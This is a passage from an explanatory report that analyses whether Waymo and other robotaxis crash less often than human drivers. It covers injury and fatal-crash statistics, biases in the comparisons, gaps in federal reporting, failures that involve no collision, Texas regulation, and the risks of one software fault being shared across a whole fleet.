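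Vehicle age also makes only a modest difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the average car and 90 percent fewer than recent models. If the average car has 100 claims, Waymo has 8 and recent models must have about 80, so being newer leaves most of the gap unexplained.

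Road speed is harder to correct for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit, so researchers can't calculate a crash rate for each limit.

Empty cars are a larger problem. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared severe crashes of driverless cars from all operators with similar human crashes. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44 percent when only cars with passengers were counted, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. This bias can't explain Waymo's whole advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's reduction was 82 percent for both airbag-deployment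 crashes and injury crashes. Empty cars also have a real safety benefit because they put fewer people at risk, though they add traffic.

The choice of crash type can even overturn a result. When Jang counted a crash as severe if either vehicle was towed, reversing accidents made up ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing accidents remained. Operators often tow a slightly damaged robotaxi because it can't continue by itself, so a tow is a poor measure of severity for these cars.

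In January 2026 the transport writer David Zipper reported in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that several independent researchers were not yet convinced that robotaxis crash less than people. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan objected that Waymo controls what it shares and that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly addresses his objection. IIHS researchers sorted the crashes themselves but relied on Waymo for the mileage. Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage about threefold to cancel out the difference they found.

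Both benchmarks also describe average drivers, not careful ones. If a careful driver is 1.8 times as safe as an average one, as in the earlier illustration, an 82 percent reduction would still make Waymo's cars about three times as safe as a careful driver.

### What the mileage reveals about deaths

At the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a Texas law firm's review of federal crash files and police accounts, lists two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars over that distance and a third in August 2026.

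| Date and place | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 January 2025, San Francisco | Several vehicles collided, including a Waymo. Initial reports did not blame the Waymo. |
| 14 September 2025, Tempe | A motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn right. Another car then struck the rider and drove off. |
| 7 August 2026, Dallas | An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the opposite lane, where he and an empty Waymo made contact at about 5 mph. |

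Nobody has established that a Waymo caused any of these deaths, but some of the accounts are preliminary or come from Waymo itself. In the Tempe case, Waymo told a local broadcaster, cited by Boing Boing (2025), that its car was yielding to a pedestrian. Reyes notes that the later hit-and-run does not explain why the motorcycle hit the Waymo. The Dallas crash began much like the Cruise accident in San Francisco, but Waymo reported that its car detected the man and slowed down.

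A fair comparison has to include these deaths, because the rate for human drivers also includes deaths that somebody else caused. Leaving out Waymo's would give it no deaths in 271 million miles, almost the 275 million that the simple test requires.

The human and driverless figures also have to use the same unit. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national statistics record one death, but both drivers were involved in a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements over the distance Waymo drove.

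If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers by this measure, the chance of two or fewer fatal crashes would be about 6 percent with six expected and 43 percent with three expected. The comparison that gives six is better, although it covers whole urban areas and all types of vehicle. It suggests that Waymo's rate is lower, but the evidence falls just short of the usual standard. The fleet had probably driven about 295 million miles by the time of the third fatal crash, in Dallas. The chance of three or fewer over that distance would be about 11 percent, so including the Dallas crash slightly weakens the evidence.

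Death rates based on so few crashes change quickly. Zipper quotes Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, who divided 127 million miles by two fatal crashes and got one per 64 million miles. That looked worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million. By June 2026, the same two crashes worked out to one per 136 million miles. Neither calculation can settle whether the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a separate result on deaths.

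Waymo's low rate of serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion. The three crashes in the "serious injury or death" category very probably include both fatal ones. Among human drivers, only about one in ten crashes in this category is fatal. Cars that rarely cause crashes could still be hit by other drivers at high speed, and such crashes are among the deadliest. On 16 November 2026, for example, a speeding car hit a Waymo stopped at a junction in Phoenix, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*. The speeding driver was taken to hospital in critical condition.

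Philip Koopman estimates that clear comparisons will be possible after about two billion miles. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would need more than eight years to drive that far, though a growing fleet could do it much sooner.

### Why other companies are hard to compare

Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, but not mileage, so nobody can tell from the reports alone whether a company has few crashes because its cars are safe or because they drive little. Reyes counts 1,538 crashes of automated vehicles in the current federal file, which runs to August 2026. Waymo's cars were in 1,273 of them, leaving 265 for all other operators. Waymo does most of the driving, so it would be expected to have most of the crashes.

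The IIHS study gives a more detailed breakdown for 2021 to 2024, including crashes with a safety driver on board.

| Company | Crashes studied | Possibly police-reportable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89 | 18% |
| Cruise | 141 | 50 | 35% |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 | 19% |
| Others | 54 | 10 | 19% |

Cruise's higher share could mean that its cars had worse crashes or fewer minor ones. The circumstances also differ, because Cruise's cars drove mostly in San Francisco and stopped making driverless trips in October 2023.

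Tesla began its robotaxi service in June 2025, after the period that the IIHS researchers studied. By October 2026, its cars had driven about 3.3 million miles without a supervisor. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 13 police-reportable crashes at the IIHS rate, and Waymo's cars about four. Researchers could start to tell which of these figures Tesla is closer to if they sorted its reports as Teoh and colleagues sorted Waymo's, and separated unsupervised trips from those with an employee on board. They could not yet compare serious-injury crashes, because human drivers would have fewer than one on average in 3.3 million miles. A spokesperson for IIHS told Zipper that there was not enough data on Tesla or Zoox to draw conclusions.

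Jang tried to compensate for the missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crashes instead of their rate. Ordinary rear-end collisions involve one striking car for every car struck. Among severe rear-end crashes, Jang found that driverless cars hit another car only about once for every eight times another car hit them. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turned across another's path also made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

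This method can include every operator, but Waymo dominates the results. Without Waymo, the estimate for rear-end crashes is similar but far less certain. The mix of crash types also doesn't show how often a company's cars crash, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

The reports are another source of error, because the operators write them. Jang used a language model to classify the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang attributes this to the way operators describe events, and therefore used the damage records for the main result. Operators also record the driver differently. When the front seat is empty, Waymo enters "none" for the driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected only reports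 marked "none" would have found 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other operators.

IIHS (2026) wrote to NHTSA asking it to require companies to report monthly mileage by location, to keep one record per crash, and to stop companies from redacting whole descriptions. These changes would let researchers compare operators without reading hundreds of reports by hand.

### Failures without a crash

In March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) points out that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data, because companies report collisions. A two-minute delay can matter a great deal to someone who is bleeding, but nobody would count the resulting harm as a car accident.

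Other failures create a risk of injury but don't injure anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. A car that illegally passes 1,000 stopped school buses without hitting a child has no injuries on its record, even though it put children in danger each time. Zipper also mentions robotaxis that drove into flood water and through a scene where police had drawn their guns.

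Liu estimates that about 95 percent of the situations in which automated vehicles crash or hand over control are routine for people. This makes the failures harder to predict from the crash rate. Waymo's cars can have far fewer collisions at intersections than human drivers and still fail to interpret directions from a police officer with a gun.

A car's safest response can also cause trouble for other road users. During the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, stranded Waymos jammed major intersections. Harms that don't involve a collision need separate measures, such as minutes of delay to emergency vehicles or illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with school buses.

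Texas can now act on failures of this kind. Since May 2026, companies have needed authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to operate commercially without a driver, and the department can restrict or suspend that authorisation if the cars endanger the public. Companies must also give emergency services a plan for dealing with their cars, and the cars must carry a recording device and insurance. Texas traffic law treats the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, but according to Reyes, any ticket goes to the car's owner or the company that holds the authorisation.

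A ticket is a weak incentive for a company with thousands of cars. The state has a strong one in the threat of suspension, which it can use before anyone is hurt. The state will still depend on police officers, firefighters and bus drivers to report incidents, because the federal crash files won't contain them.

### One fault in every car

A bad human driver endangers the people around one car, but a fault in Waymo's software is present in every car that runs the same version. Suppose a fault makes a car pass a stopped school bus illegally in one of every 100 encounters. If each of 4,000 cars meets one bus a week, the fleet will commit an average of 40 violations a week, compared with one for a human driver who meets one bus a week and always passes it illegally.

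Shared faults can also make failures happen together. Suppose 4,000 human-driven cars each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day. On average, four will break down each day, and more than 15 will break down on the same day only about once in 500 years. Now suppose a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis has a shared fault that stops all of them on one day in 1,000. The average is still four a day, but about once every three years all 4,000 stop at once. Tow trucks and remote staff that could easily deal with four cars would be overwhelmed.

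An average over many years can hide a recent rise in crashes. Waymo's fleet drove nearly four million miles a week in the first half of 2026. If an update had tripled its rate of injury crashes for the last three weeks of June, the reduction since the service began would have fallen only from 82 percent to 81. For this reason, Koopman wants companies to reset the mileage count after major updates. Zipper reports that the engineer Missy Cummings suspected that a faulty update caused the school bus violations. Waymo did not address that possibility directly, but said it tests every major update thoroughly.

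A large fleet does make some faults easier to detect. At its usual rate, Waymo would expect two or three injury crashes a week. If an update made its cars only as safe as the human benchmark, the number would rise to about 15, and the company could notice within days. It could then return every car to the previous version, whereas nobody could correct 4,000 bad human drivers that quickly. But the company can detect a change this fast only in failures that are common. If an update raised the rate of fatal crashes to the human level, the fleet would have about one every 12 weeks, and the first might be mistaken for chance. Companies can limit the damage by sending each update to a small part of the fleet first. Even then, a fault that appears only in a rare event, such as a citywide power cut, could reach every car before anyone discovers it.
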